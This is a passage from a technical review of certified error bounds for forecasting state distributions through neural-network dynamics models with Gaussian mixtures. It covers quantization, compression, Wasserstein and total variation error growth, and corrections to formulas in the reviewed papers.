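α = (1 + t)a², β = (1 + 1/t)b²

for any t > 0. In the cell around 0.609, with a = 0.564, b = 0.003 and t = 0.1, ordinary lines give α = 0.35 and β = 0.0001, while slopes give α = 0.353 and β = 0. If every cell had these constants, the step from x(1) to x(2) would get a bound of 0.0355 from the lines and 0.034 from the slopes. So a program that already has the lines for the total variation bound could reuse them here at little cost.

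### Constants that hold everywhere

The theorem for ambiguity balls needs constants that hold for all x. In the running example, the best global factor for the location c = 1 is the slope of the steepest line from (1, 0.609) to another point on the graph. That line touches the graph at about x = −0.46 and has slope 0.653, so α = 0.653² ≈ 0.43. The Lipschitz constant would give α = 0.64.

The improvement disappears if another location lies at zero. The graph has its full slope of 0.8 there, so α can't be below 0.64. The ball theorem uses the largest α of all locations, so one location at zero raises the constant for all of them.

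Finding the best global factor for a real network requires covering the whole space with finitely many regions. If every output is bounded, the far regions are easy to handle. Two outputs of the single neuron differ by at most 1.6, so beyond a distance of 4 from the location the ratio is at most 0.4. The output of a ReLU network can grow without bound, so only the network's slopes limit the ratio far away.

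Slopes can be very loose, however, because the method treats the neurons as independent. Two neurons can represent the identity function exactly:

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Bounding the two terms separately gives 2, because each has a chord slope between 0 and 1 and the upper limits add. The slope of f never reaches 2, since each neuron is inactive when the other is active. Multiplying the norms of the two weight matrices, another common way to bound a Lipschitz constant, also gives √2 × √2 = 2. Using smaller regions reduces the excess, but covering a large part of the space takes many of them.

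Adams and colleagues attribute the slowly growing error of their pendulum network to the difficulty of finding tight global constants, and they list less conservative constants as one of two directions for further work. If the network can still be trained, a designer can also train it to be easier to bound. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability* does this by adding a penalty to the training loss that grows with the size of the certified enclosures. A similar penalty could target α directly, although that paper deals with bounded disturbances and doesn't test this.

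### Trading α for β

Finding the best combination of pairs for all locations is generally intractable, so Figueiredo and colleagues consider only two candidates for each location, (α, 0) and (0, β). The pair (0, β) exists only if f is bounded.

The algorithm starts with an α for each location and then replaces the largest ones. Let r = θ + θ_d be the radius of the ball plus the quantization error.

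1. Compute αₖ and βₖ for each location.
2. Sort the locations from the largest α to the smallest.
3. Take the bound with no replacements, r times the ρ-th root of the largest α.
4. Switch the first location in the list to its β. The bound becomes (α₂r^ρ + π₁β₁)^(1/ρ), where α₂ is the largest α that remains.
5. Continue down the list as long as the bound falls, and stop at the first replacement that doesn't lower it.

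To see the effect, we add a second neuron to the running example:

g(x) = 0.8 tanh(x) + 0.1 tanh(100(x − 1)).

The new neuron acts as a switch that raises the output by 0.2 near x = 1. Suppose the ball's center is normal with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1. With seven locations at 0, 0.2, …, 1.2 and a radius θ = 0.01, r is 0.0675. The network's slope at x = 1 is 10.3. A factor of at most 1.28 is enough at every other location.

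| Locations that use β | Largest remaining factor (√α) | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10.3 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.10 |
| 1 and 0.8 | 1.19 | 0.54 |

The cell around 1 has a probability of only 0.00135, so its β of 2.3 adds little to the sum, and the bound falls by a factor of almost seven. The cell around 0.8 has a probability of 0.16. Giving it an allowance would add far more to the bound than the small reduction in α would remove, so the algorithm stops with the bound at 0.10.

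Without the switch, replacing locations helps little. The same seven locations for the original neuron give 0.0540 with no replacements. Replacing the location 0 lowers this by about 1 per cent, and the next replacement raises it.

The stopping rule can miss a much better bound. Suppose two unlikely locations share the largest α, as happens when the system and the locations are symmetric about zero. Replacing the first adds its β to the sum but leaves the largest α unchanged, because the second location still has it. The bound rises, so the algorithm stops before replacing both. The result is still valid, but larger than necessary. Continuing to the end of the list and keeping the smallest value would avoid this and take almost no extra time, since the slow computation is in the first step.

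### From coordinates to a norm

Bound propagation limits each output coordinate separately, so a last step must combine these limits to get α and β, which limit the length of the whole vector. This step is incorrect in the 2025 paper by Figueiredo and colleagues, at least as printed.

Suppose f(x) − f(c) lies between the vectors b₋ and b₊ in every coordinate. The paper sets β to the larger of ‖b₋‖^ρ and ‖b₊‖^ρ. But a vector that takes some coordinates from one limit and some from the other can be longer than both. For example, if b₋ = (−1, 0) and b₊ = (0, 1), both limits have length 1, but the vector (−1, 1) lies between them and has length 2^(1/ρ), which is √2 when ρ = 2.

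The printed formula can be wrong even when the limits are as tight as possible. For a network with the two outputs −ReLU(x) and ReLU(x), on the interval from −1 to 1 and with its location at −1, these values are the tightest possible limits. At x = 1 the network's deviation is (−1, 1). The correct value of β for order 2 is 2, but the printed formula gives 1.

Layers of sigmoid units, which Figueiredo and colleagues use in their experiments, can have the same problem. If the location's image is (0.9, 0.1), the deviations range from (−0.9, −0.1) to (0.1, 0.9). Both vectors have length 0.91, but the network may be able to produce deviations close to (−0.9, 0.9), which has length 1.27.

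The formula for α has the same flaw. It uses the larger of ‖A₋‖^ρ and ‖A₊‖^ρ, which gives a factor of 0.5 for the two-output ReLU network instead of the true 0.707.

The printed value is too small by at most a factor of 2^(1/ρ), whatever the dimension. Each coordinate of the deviation is no larger than the corresponding coordinate of one of the two limits, so the ρ-th power of the deviation's length is at most ‖b₋‖^ρ + ‖b₊‖^ρ, which is at most twice the larger term. The understatement is therefore at most 41 per cent of the printed value for order 2 and 100 per cent for order 1. The value isn't understated for a single output, so the running example isn't affected.

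A safe formula for β takes the larger limit in each coordinate before adding:

β = Σᵢ max(|b₋,ᵢ|, |b₊,ᵢ|)^ρ.

For α, we can split the enclosure into its midpoint and its half-width:

α = (‖(A₋ + A₊)/2‖ + ‖(A₊ − A₋)/2‖)^ρ.

This works because f(x) − f(c) differs from the midpoint, ½(A₋ + A₊)(x − c), by at most ½(A₊ − A₋)(x − c) in each coordinate. By the triangle inequality, the length of f(x) − f(c) is then at most the sum of the two lengths. If the enclosure is tight, the second norm is close to zero and adds almost nothing to the bound. In the ReLU example, both norms are 0.354, and their sum is the true factor.

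The copy of the paper on the website of Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani, one of its authors, has the same formulas. The published version of Adams and colleagues' paper refers to them for its own constants, without restating or correcting them. Both groups also released code, which may well use a safe formula, so the misprint doesn't prove that any reported bound is too small.

Readers can also repair a single step by doubling every α and β, which multiplies the bound for that step by exactly 2^(1/ρ). For Mountain Car, this would raise the reported first-step bound from 0.055 to 0.077. The repair causes more trouble over many steps, because the factor applies at each one. At order 2, a factor of 0.8 per step would become 1.13, and the argument that the error stays bounded would fail. The midpoint formula is a much better repair for long forecasts.

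### Networks with random weights

So far the network has been a fixed function. A learned dynamics model may also represent uncertainty by making the network random. Bayesian neural networks do this by giving the weights a probability distribution, and dropout does it by switching off neurons at random. The output of such a network is random and generally not Gaussian, even when the current state is known exactly.

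Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*, approximate that output by a Gaussian mixture with a certified Wasserstein error of order 2. Their method treats the layers of the network much as the earlier methods treat time steps. For a known input x and Gaussian weights, the first layer's sums are exactly Gaussian. Each later layer then takes three steps:

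1. Quantize the distribution of the sums that enter the activation functions.
2. Apply the activation functions to the locations, which is exact.
3. Multiply by the random weights and add the random biases. For a fixed vector a of activations, a neuron with weights of mean m and covariance S and an independent bias of mean b and variance v produces a Gaussian with mean mᵀa + b and variance aᵀSa + v.

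The result is a Gaussian mixture with one component per location, which becomes the input to the next layer. The random weights smooth the distribution, as noise does in a dynamical system. Unlike additive noise, they give the components different widths, because the variance depends on a.

A coupling argument shows how the error moves through a layer. Give the true network and the approximation the same random weight matrix W, drawn independently of the earlier layers. If the activations have Lipschitz constant L_σ, the error after the layer is at most

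e_next ≤ √λ · L_σ · (e + θ_d),

where e is the error before the layer, θ_d is the quantization error and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the average of WᵀW. Adams, Patanè and colleagues bound the separate approximation steps and combine the results with interval arithmetic.

Suppose the network in the running example has random weights, so that it is W₁ tanh(W₀x), where W₀ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 and W₁ has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.05. For the input x = 1, W₀x is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. We quantize it with locations 0.8, 1 and 1.2, whose cells have probabilities 0.16, 0.68 and 0.16. The output is then approximately a mixture of three Gaussians with means 0.531, 0.609 and 0.667 and standard deviations 0.033, 0.038 and 0.042. The quantization error is 0.058 and √λ is √(0.8² + 0.05²) = 0.802, so the mixture is within 0.046 of the true output distribution.

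Random weights make repeated quantization necessary because each layer turns points back into a continuous distribution. With fixed weights, this procedure would have no advantage. Weighted points would stay weighted points from layer to layer, so it is enough to quantize once at the input and send the locations through the whole network exactly. The layer-by-layer error bound can also be looser because it multiplies one factor per layer. For the two-neuron identity network, it gave 2 instead of 1.

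Adams, Patanè and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of inputs, a large enough mixture brings the error below any chosen level. They note that approximating the output with independent samples gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability and relies on assumptions, such as bounded support, that network outputs usually violate.

In their illustration, a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons learned a noisy sum of sine waves. A mixture of 10 components reproduces the network's mean and spread across a grid of 100 inputs. They also tested fully connected and convolutional networks on the standard small-image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on several regression datasets. In practice, a fairly small number of components was generally enough for an accurate approximation. However, deeper networks need more computation to reach a given error, and a small measured error doesn't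 imply an equally small certified one.

The error bound is also piecewise differentiable in the parameters of the weight distribution, so an optimizer can lower it. Adams, Patanè and colleagues use this to make an untrained network behave like a chosen Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The same technique could build prior knowledge into a dynamics model before training, for example that the motion is smooth.

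To forecast with a probabilistic dynamics model, we could quantize the current state distribution and compute a certified mixture for the network's output at each location. The next state's distribution would then be approximately the weighted sum of these mixtures, blurred by any additional noise. The bound also needs to cover states between locations. For the network W tanh(x), with W distributed like W₁ above, using the same W for a state and its location gives a factor of 0.802 instead of 0.8, so the random weight hardly changes this part of the bound.

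The calculation above is valid if the system draws new weights at every time step. In a Bayesian model, however, the weights are usually unknown but constant, so one draw applies to the whole trajectory. If W is higher than expected, it raises the state at the first step and again at the second. Starting from x(0) = 1, the uncertainty about W contributes a standard deviation of about 0.049 to x(2) if W is constant, but only 0.035 if the forecast draws a new W at each step. The certified error of each layer doesn't include this difference. A guarantee for constant weights would require tracking the joint distribution of the state and the weights, which has a dimension for every weight in the network.

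## How many components are needed and where they go

The network determines the constants in the error bounds, but the user chooses how many cells to use and where to put them. Each cell becomes one component of the next mixture, so this choice affects both the size of the bound and how much computation it requires.

### Cutting the cells that contribute most

The total variation bound is a sum with one term per cell, the cell's probability times the largest kernel distance s inside it. In their 2024 paper, Figueiredo and colleagues use these terms to decide where to add components:

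1. Take the box that holds nearly all of the current mixture, and keep halving its sides until each cell holds about 1 per cent of the probability.
2. Compute each cell's term.
3. Cut every cell whose term exceeds a threshold γ into 2^d equal boxes by halving each side, where d is the number of dimensions.
4. Compute the new terms, and repeat until the bound is small enough.

Cutting the largest terms first makes sense because, for a fixed number of small cells, the bound is lowest when all terms are equal. In one dimension, a cell of width h has a term proportional to pgh², where p is the density there and g is the slope of f. If this term is larger in one place than in another, narrowing the cells where it is larger and widening them where it is smaller lowers the bound without changing the number of cells.

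If the running example starts from a standard normal distribution, 80 cells of equal width between −4 and 4 give a bound of about 0.10 for the first step. Choosing the widths of the 80 cells so that their terms in the bound are equal reduces it to about 0.04. These cells are about 0.03 wide near zero, where the density and the slope are both highest, and almost 0.3 wide at x = 2.

Figueiredo and colleagues tested the algorithm on one step of their two-dimensional polynomial system.

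| Rounds of cutting | Noise variance 1: bound | Components | Noise variance 0.001: bound | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 121 | 0.471 | 127 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 485 | 0.279 | 509 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 1,937 | 0.151 | 2,033 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 7,667 | 0.078 | 8,108 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 26,288 | 0.039 | 32,213 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 31,070 | 0.020 | 127,220 |

With little noise, the same bound of 0.020 requires about 1,000 times as many components. Each further halving of the bound requires four times as many, so a bound of 0.002 would take roughly 13 million.

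Each cut turns one cell into four, so we can work out from these counts how selective the algorithm was. At variance 0.001, it cut every cell in the box in the first two rounds and still cut 98 per cent in the fifth. The threshold was between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, far below the average starting term of 0.004, so in this test the algorithm mostly refined the whole grid. At variance 1, it cut only 6 per cent of the cells in the fifth round, and the bound barely changed.

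Halving every side is also wasteful if f changes along only one axis. Two pieces would be enough, but the algorithm makes four in two dimensions and 1,024 in ten. The splitting rules that Kulik and LeGrand compare pick a direction first, and a certified method could pick one by computing the bound for a cut along each axis.

### Grids for a Wasserstein bound

For a Wasserstein bound, the locations should make the quantization error θ_d small. The best locations in the plane generally have polygonal cells, and the Gaussian probability of a polygon has no simple formula. The methods therefore use a grid of boxes aligned with the covariance axes. Alwash (2025) describes the usual construction in a Delft master's thesis, *Quantization of Gaussian Mixture Models*. It finds the best points on each axis separately and then takes all their combinations.

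On such a grid, the squared errors of the axes add up. If the Gaussian has variance λⱼ along axis j and the grid has nⱼ points there, then

θ_d² = λ₁e(n₁) + … + λ_d e(n_d),

where e(n) is the smallest mean squared error with which n points can represent a standard normal variable. It is 1 for one point, 0.363 for two, 0.190 for three, 0.080 for five and 0.023 for ten. At the optimum, each point is the mean of its cell, and each boundary lies halfway between two points. The three locations that represented x(1) in the first section meet both conditions. Their error was 0.044, while three points spaced 0.2 apart would have an error of 0.058.

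We can also use the formula to decide how to divide the points among the axes. The noise in the pendulum network has variances of 0.0001 and 0.0005. A grid of ten points has an error of 0.0087 with two points along the narrow axis and five along the wide one, compared with 0.0138 when those numbers are swapped.

This placement ignores the network, so it may place points along a direction that f flattens. Figueiredo and colleagues (2025) accept this because a small θ_d still guarantees a small error after f. They prove that the locations need to be chosen only for the center of the ambiguity ball, since the extra error from quantization is at most the error at the center, whatever the radius.

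The comparison between optimized and uniform grids uses functions that scale each coordinate and clip the result at a limit. Both grids have the same number of points on each axis, so only the spacing differs.

| Dimensions | 100 points: optimized / uniform | 1,000 points: optimized / uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0280 / 0.0487 | 0.0087 / 0.0169 |
| 2 | 0.0723 / 0.1566 | 0.0248 / 0.0539 |
| 3 | 0.0818 / 0.3532 | 0.0410 / 0.1801 |
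| 4 | 0.4078 / 0.7935 | 0.2111 / 0.6161 |

The optimized grid is better in every row, by a factor of about two to four. Comparing rows does not show how the error grows with dimension, because the function and the distribution also change between them.

The three-dimensional test is also odd as printed, because only the third output coordinate varies noticeably. The function f triples the first coordinate, which has mean 3 and standard deviation 0.14, and cuts the result off at 2, so the output is practically always 2. It multiplies the second coordinate by 0.001. The third output has a standard deviation of 0.035, so a single location at the mean would have a true error of 0.035, which is less than the bound of 0.041 for 1,000 optimized points. The bound is large in this test because the constants for f are loose, which better placement of the points can't fix.

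### Quantizing a mixture

After the first step, the distribution to quantize is a mixture. Giving every component its own grid produces many redundant points where components overlap. A single grid for the whole mixture avoids this, but wastes points on the empty space between distant components.

Alwash proposes a compromise with several local grids:

1. Draw about 100 samples per component and group them with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions and does not need to know their number in advance.
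2. Put a box around each cluster, enlarge the boxes into the gaps between them, and merge any that overlap.
3. Fit a Gaussian to each cluster and place the best grid for that Gaussian inside the box.
4. Send all the probability outside the boxes to one extra location, z.

The space outside the boxes is not a box, so its error has no direct formula. Alwash gets it by subtraction. The bound on the squared error starts with the mean squared distance moved when the whole mixture is sent to z. For each box, it then subtracts the contribution from sending the box's probability to z and adds the contribution from sending it to the local grid. All these terms have closed forms when the components share the same covariance axes, as they do here. The boxes must not overlap, or the computed bound could be too small. The samples affect only where the boxes go, so a poor sample can make the bound larger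 but can't invalidate it.

Alwash compared the three approaches on two mixtures in the plane.

| Mixture | Locations | Local grids | One grid per component | One uniform grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightly packed | about 100 | 0.355 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| Widely spaced | about 200 | 0.385 | 0.439 | 0.748 |

The local grids perform better in both cases, but only slightly better than separate grids when the components are far apart. Low noise can produce such mixtures, with narrow, widely spaced components.

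Larger tests used only tightly packed components. Errors were measured relative to the overall size of the distribution, so a single location has an error close to 1. For 99 components, the local grids had an error of 0.17 and the separate grids 0.96, with about 100 locations each. The results for 21 to about 50 components exaggerate the difference. With 22 components, for example, the separate grids used only about 23 of the 100 locations allowed. With 20 components, the separate grids used 90 locations and had an error of 0.55, compared with 0.17 for the local grids.

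The thesis also tests mixtures in up to 60 dimensions and presents the method as efficient there. The method runs quickly, but 100 locations do not describe such a distribution well. In ten dimensions, the relative error was already 0.69, so using 100 locations reduced the error by less than a third compared with using a single location.

### Compression

If each of ten components gets its own grid of 100 points, the next mixture has 1,000 components, and the one after that has 100,000. Adams and colleagues therefore include an optional compression step. After the network moves the points and before the noise blurs them, a clustering algorithm sorts them into N groups. Each group is then replaced by one point with the group's combined weight.

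To find the error, they compute the Wasserstein distance between the two lists of points. Let πᵢ be the weight of the old point yᵢ, and ρⱼ the weight of the new point zⱼ. The program chooses how much weight γᵢⱼ to move from yᵢ to zⱼ so as to

minimize Σ γᵢⱼ‖yᵢ − zⱼ‖²,

subject to γᵢⱼ ≥ 0, Σⱼ γᵢⱼ = πᵢ and Σᵢ γᵢⱼ = ρⱼ.

This is a linear program, and the square root of its minimum is the compression error for order 2. If every old point goes to its nearest new point, that plan is optimal, and a simple sum gives the same answer.

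In the running example, the neuron sends the three locations for x(1) to 0.361, 0.435 and 0.499. Replacing all three with their mean, 0.432, has a compression error of 0.051 and raises the bound for x(2) from 0.035 to 0.086. The resulting single Gaussian is only about 0.015 away from the true distribution, because the three components are less than one standard deviation apart and the noise blurs them together. The bound is larger because the compression error is calculated from the points before the noise is added.

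Comparing the mixtures after adding the noise doesn't automatically help. Adams, Patanè and colleagues use a distance between Gaussian mixtures that is also computed by a linear program, where the coefficient for each pair of components is the Wasserstein distance between them. When all components share one covariance, this equals the distance between their means, so the result is again 0.051.

Moving a component also changes the mixture's total variation distance from the original by at most the component's weight times the total variation distance between the old component and the new one. For the three components above, these bounds add up to 0.15.

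For the pendulum network, Adams and colleagues report these radii after 20 steps:

| Quantization points | 1 component | 5 components | 10 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.554 | 0.492 | 0.447 |
| 100 | 0.466 | 0.423 | 0.391 |
| 1,000 | 0.424 | 0.392 | 0.355 |

The paper concludes that about 100 quantization points are enough, and increasing the number to 1,000 reduces the radius by only 7 to 9 per cent. The number of components matters about as much. The radius is still falling at ten components, the largest number tested, so a user with more computing time should probably try more than ten.

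The gain from extra components may look small because a richer mixture has more spread to compress. With a single component, every step discards all the spread that the state had built up before the latest noise, whereas a ten-component mixture keeps much of it and the next step must compress it again.

### Where the compression error belongs

The preprint by Adams and colleagues adds the compression error in the wrong place. Compression happens after f has moved the points, so its error should go directly into the new radius. Their algorithm instead adds it to the old radius, which the bound then multiplies by the network's constant. With Lipschitz constant L, noise radius θ_w and compression error θ_c, the two rules are

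printed: θₜ₊₁ = θ_w + L(θₜ + θ_d + θ_c)

correct: θₜ₊₁ = θ_w + L(θₜ + θ_d) + θ_c.

The correct rule follows from the triangle inequality, because the compressed mixture lies within θ_c of the uncompressed one. The radius from the printed rule is valid but larger than necessary when L is above 1, and it can be too small when f is contractive.

The running example shows that this can make the guarantee false. Quantizing a standard normal initial distribution with 1,000 points and compressing the result to one component gives a quantization error below 0.002 and a compression error of 0.502. With L = 0.8, the printed rule then gives a radius of about 0.403. But x(1) has a standard deviation of 0.512 and the single component has one of 0.1, so their Wasserstein distance is at least 0.412, which exceeds the radius.

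We can use the published radii to check whether the mistake is only a misprint. The system of four connected water tanks is linear, and the matrix that Figueiredo and colleagues gave for it in 2025 yields L = 0.747, so we can calculate the radius after 20 steps for one component and for the best grid of each size.

| Quantization points | Reported radius | Printed rule | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
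| 10 | 0.524 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.456 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

The reported values match the printed rule, so the program that produced them very likely contains the same mistake. They are valid as radii around the mixture before the last compression, and adding the last compression error, about 0.1 here, corrects them. The reported radii probably still contain the true distribution, because its distance from the single component is only about 0.07 when the noise follows its model. For the pendulum, the constant is just above 1, so the two rules give almost the same radii.

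### Cost and dimension

The algorithm computes the weights of the next mixture from the probability of each cell under each component. Figueiredo and colleagues report that this step takes up most of the running time of their total variation method, and that its time grows with the square of the number of components. For the mixture with 127,220 components, a next step with as many cells would need about 16 billion such probabilities. Each one takes less computation on a complete grid. On a grid of 32 by 32 cells, a component needs only 64 one-dimensional probabilities, 32 for each axis, and multiplying each one from the first axis by each one from the second gives all 1,024 cell probabilities.

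The number of dimensions is a harder limit. For the Wasserstein method, Figueiredo and colleagues prove in 2025 that a uniform grid achieves an error ε after f, at order 2, if the number of cells inside a large cube with side r is at least

N = (√(2d) · L · r / ε)^d.

Suppose L is 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.1 in every direction, and the cube covers four standard deviations on either side of the mean, so r is 0.8. For an error of 0.01, the formula gives 91 cells in one dimension, about 16,000 in two, about a billion in four, and more than 10²⁴ in ten.

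These numbers are higher than necessary. The proof allows a state to be a full side length from the center of its cell in each coordinate, but it can be at most half a side away, so N is too large by a factor of 2^d. Better placement reduces N further. But for any distribution with a density, the error of even the best quantization falls only like N^(−1/d), so halving the error always takes about 2^d times as many points.

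The methods can still handle a system with many dimensions if only a few of them matter. Adams and colleagues present the four-dimensional tanks as evidence that their approach works in higher dimensions. The noise in that system has standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1, 0.014 and 0.032, and the best grid of up to ten points is three by three, with no division along the last two axes. Even with 1,000 points, the third axis stays undivided. The resulting radii are also loose, since the smallest is 0.325 and the root mean square distance of the state from its own mean is only about 0.21.

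The ten-dimensional network layer that Figueiredo and colleagues tested in 2025 is easier still. Its output hardly varies, because either its weights are very small or its inputs are nearly certain, and a single location at the mean has a true error of about 0.012. None of these experiments includes a network with many inputs that are both uncertain and influential, for which the exponent d applies in full.

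## How the error grows over time

Every step of a forecast starts from the previous mixture, which already has an error. The bounds for a single step therefore lead to two laws for a long forecast:

total variation: Vₜ₊₁ = Vₜ + Sₜ

Wasserstein: θₜ₊₁ = θ_w + L(θₜ + θ_d).

Vₜ and θₜ are the total variation and Wasserstein error bounds at step t, and Sₜ is the total variation error that the next step adds. In the Wasserstein law, θ_d is the quantization error, θ_w is the radius of the ball that contains the true noise distribution, and L is the Lipschitz constant of f. The total variation law carries earlier errors forward unchanged, whatever the network does. The Wasserstein law multiplies them by L at each step, so they shrink if L is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

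### Total variation errors add up

The theorem that Figueiredo and colleagues published in 2024 relies only on the fact that a transition kernel never increases the total variation distance between two distributions. In three of their four experiments, the average bound over the forecast is about half the final bound, as we would expect if every step adds roughly the same amount. In the fourth, the unstable polynomial system, the average is only about two fifths of the final bound. Later steps add more than earlier ones in this system, probably because the state moves outwards to where the polynomial is steeper.

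In their 2025 paper, Figueiredo and colleagues object that total variation bounds grow linearly with time whatever f is. That is true of the published theorem, but a better law is available when the kernels of any two states overlap. Let

δ = sup TV(N(f(x), Σ), N(f(x′), Σ)), over all pairs of states x and x′.

One step of the exact dynamics multiplies the total variation distance between two distributions by at most δ, which is called Dobrushin's coefficient.

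The proof extends the coupling argument for the published theorem. Before the step, two copies of the system differ with probability TV(P, Q). Copies in the same state remain equal after the step. If the copies are in different states x and x′, we draw their next states from the best coupling of the two kernels, so that they differ with probability at most δ. The copies therefore differ after the step with probability at most δ · TV(P, Q).

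The error bound follows Vₜ₊₁ = δVₜ + Sₜ. If δ is below 1 and Sₜ never exceeds S, the bound stays at or below S/(1 − δ) for a forecast of any length.

In the running example, two outputs of the neuron differ by at most 1.6, so δ = erf(1.6 / (2√2 σ)) for noise of standard deviation σ. With σ = 1, δ is 0.58. Cells of width 0.2 then add at most 0.032 to the error per step. The published bound passes 1 after 32 steps, while the bound with δ stays below 0.076 at every step. With the usual σ = 0.1, δ differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁵, so the bound with δ is practically no better than the published one.

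δ is 0.9 or less only if the range of f spans at most about 3.3 standard deviations of the noise. If f is unbounded, it can map two states arbitrarily far apart, so δ is 1 for Gaussian noise of any size. None of the four systems in the 2024 experiments would benefit.

### Old errors can fade over several steps

With noise of 0.1, two copies of the single-neuron system cannot merge in one step if they start far apart, but they can move closer first. Give them the same noise for k − 1 steps. Their images under f are then at most 1.6 × 0.8^(k−1) apart when the k-th noise arrives, so the coefficient for k steps together is

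δₖ ≤ erf(1.6 × 0.8^(k−1) / (2√2 σ)).

For σ = 0.1, this gives 0.72 over ten steps and 0.09 over twenty. An error that entered the forecast k steps ago has passed through k steps of the exact dynamics since then, so it counts only with weight δₖ:

Vₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + δ₁Sₜ₋₂ + δ₂Sₜ₋₃ + … + δₜ₋₁S₀.

The Wasserstein law gives another way to bound the total variation distance. For noise of 0.1 in one dimension, the total variation distance after the noise is at most about four times the Wasserstein distance before it, so if the Wasserstein bound stays small, the total variation distance does too. The table compares the results for cells of width 0.02, with known noise.

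| Approximated steps | Total variation, errors added up | Total variation, with δₖ | Total variation, from the Wasserstein bound | Wasserstein bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.023 |
| 50 | above 1 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.023 |

Going through Wasserstein distance gives a tighter bound here because Dobrushin's coefficient depends on the worst pair of states, whose images are 1.6 apart. Quantization moves a state by at most 0.01, and two copies that start that close stay close. Even the bound of 0.09 is far above the actual total variation distance, which settles at about 0.0004.

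### The fixed point of the Wasserstein law

If L is below 1, the Wasserstein law has one radius that it leaves unchanged. Setting θₜ₊₁ = θₜ = θ* and solving gives

θ* = θ_w/(1 − L) + Lθ_d/(1 − L).

Subtracting θ* = θ_w + L(θ* + θ_d) from the law gives θₜ₊₁ − θ* = L(θₜ − θ*), so the gap to the fixed point shrinks by the factor L at every step, whatever the starting radius. Adams and colleagues use the Banach fixed point theorem to prove the same limit when the quantization error never exceeds θ_d.

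Uncertainty about the starting distribution disappears in the long run, but uncertainty about the noise remains because every step adds it again. Adding quantization points reduces only the second term of θ*.

For the single neuron, L = 0.8 and the fixed point is 5θ_w + 4θ_d. Cells of width 0.2 have a quantization error of 0.058, so with known noise the radius settles at 0.23, closing 99 per cent of the gap in 21 steps. The actual distance settles at about 0.013. Reducing the cell width to 0.02 lowers the radius to 0.023. The uniform noise considered earlier, with θ_w = 0.021, adds about 0.11 to either radius.

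Compression errors enter the law in the same way as θ_w, so they are also multiplied by 1/(1 − L). In the running example, compressing the mixture to one component at every step adds about 0.08 to the radius each time. The radius then settles near 0.40 even with very fine quantization, although the single Gaussian is only about 0.06 away from the true distribution.

The fixed-point theorem in the 2025 paper by Figueiredo and colleagues requires the map to be contractive in the state and the noise together. Additive noise violates this condition, because a change in the noise changes the next state by the same amount. The paper covers additive noise in a separate remark, where quantizing the noise adds a constant error at each step. In the running example with cells of width 0.2, the 0.058 per step that Gaussian mixtures avoid would add 0.29 to the settled radius, more than everything else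 in the bound.

When L = 1, the radius grows by θ_w + θ_d at every step, much like the total variation bound. When L > 1, the radius grows exponentially unless the allowances (the constants β) prevent it.

### Formal and sampled errors after fifty steps

Figueiredo and colleagues ran the three systems from their first-step comparison for 50 steps, again using samples to estimate the actual distances. Their approximations are discrete, but the error from earlier steps passes through f in the same way as with Gaussian mixtures.

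| System | Step | Estimated distance | Bound with fitted constants | Bound with Lipschitz constant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network layer, 3 dimensions | 5 | 0.010 | 0.156 | 0.310 |
| | 10 | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.345 |
| | 50 | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.356 |
| Four water tanks | 5 | 0.064 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| | 10 | 0.077 | 0.517 | 0.517 |
| | 50 | 0.077 | 0.479 | 0.479 |
| Mountain Car | 5 | 0.041 | 1.44 | 2.94 |
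| | 10 | 0.076 | 3.00 | 99 |
| | 50 | 0.068 | 3.18 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |

The estimated distances hardly change after the first few steps, so the approximations lose little further accuracy. The bounds for the network layer and the tanks also settle, at 16 and 6 times the estimates, respectively. The tank bound peaks at 0.526 in step 8 and then falls. This is consistent with the law because θ_d is not constant but shrinks as the tanks' wide starting distribution contracts.

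A bound that settles can still be too large to be useful. From the network layer's weights and noise, we can estimate that the long-run root mean square distance between its state and the mean is only about 0.06. A forecast that put all the probability on the mean would therefore have an error of about 0.06, less than half the certified bound of 0.160. The bound still limits where the mean can be, but it is too loose to verify anything about the shape of the distribution.

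The certified error bound of 3.18 for Mountain Car adds no information. Figueiredo and colleagues present its fixed point as a success because their bound converges while the plain Lipschitz bound grows without limit. But the map clips both coordinates to [−0.5, 1.2], so its outputs lie almost exactly in a square with sides of 1.7 and a diagonal of 2.4. Any two distributions on that square are within 2.4 of each other. A single Gaussian at the centre of the square, with the covariance of the noise, guarantees an error of at most about 1.2 without using the car's dynamics. A program could at least compare its bound with the diameter of the map's range and keep the smaller value.

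The plain Lipschitz bound for Mountain Car roughly doubles at every step, and the published values fit a Lipschitz constant of exactly 2. A constant of 1.63 would be enough, because the matrix in the map stretches distances by a factor of at most 1.62 and the cosine term adds less than 0.01. Even then, the bound would pass a billion by step 50.

### Uncertain noise

Adams and colleagues varied θ_w and measured the radius after 20 steps, this time with Gaussian mixtures. The values below are for a starting radius of 0.001.

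| Noise radius θ_w | Pendulum network | Four water tanks | Double spiral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.423 | 0.358 | 0.054 |
| 0.01 | 0.610 | 0.393 | 0.099 |
| 0.1 | 2.488 | 0.748 | 0.544 |

(Their caption gives ten components after compression, but the values match their results for five.)

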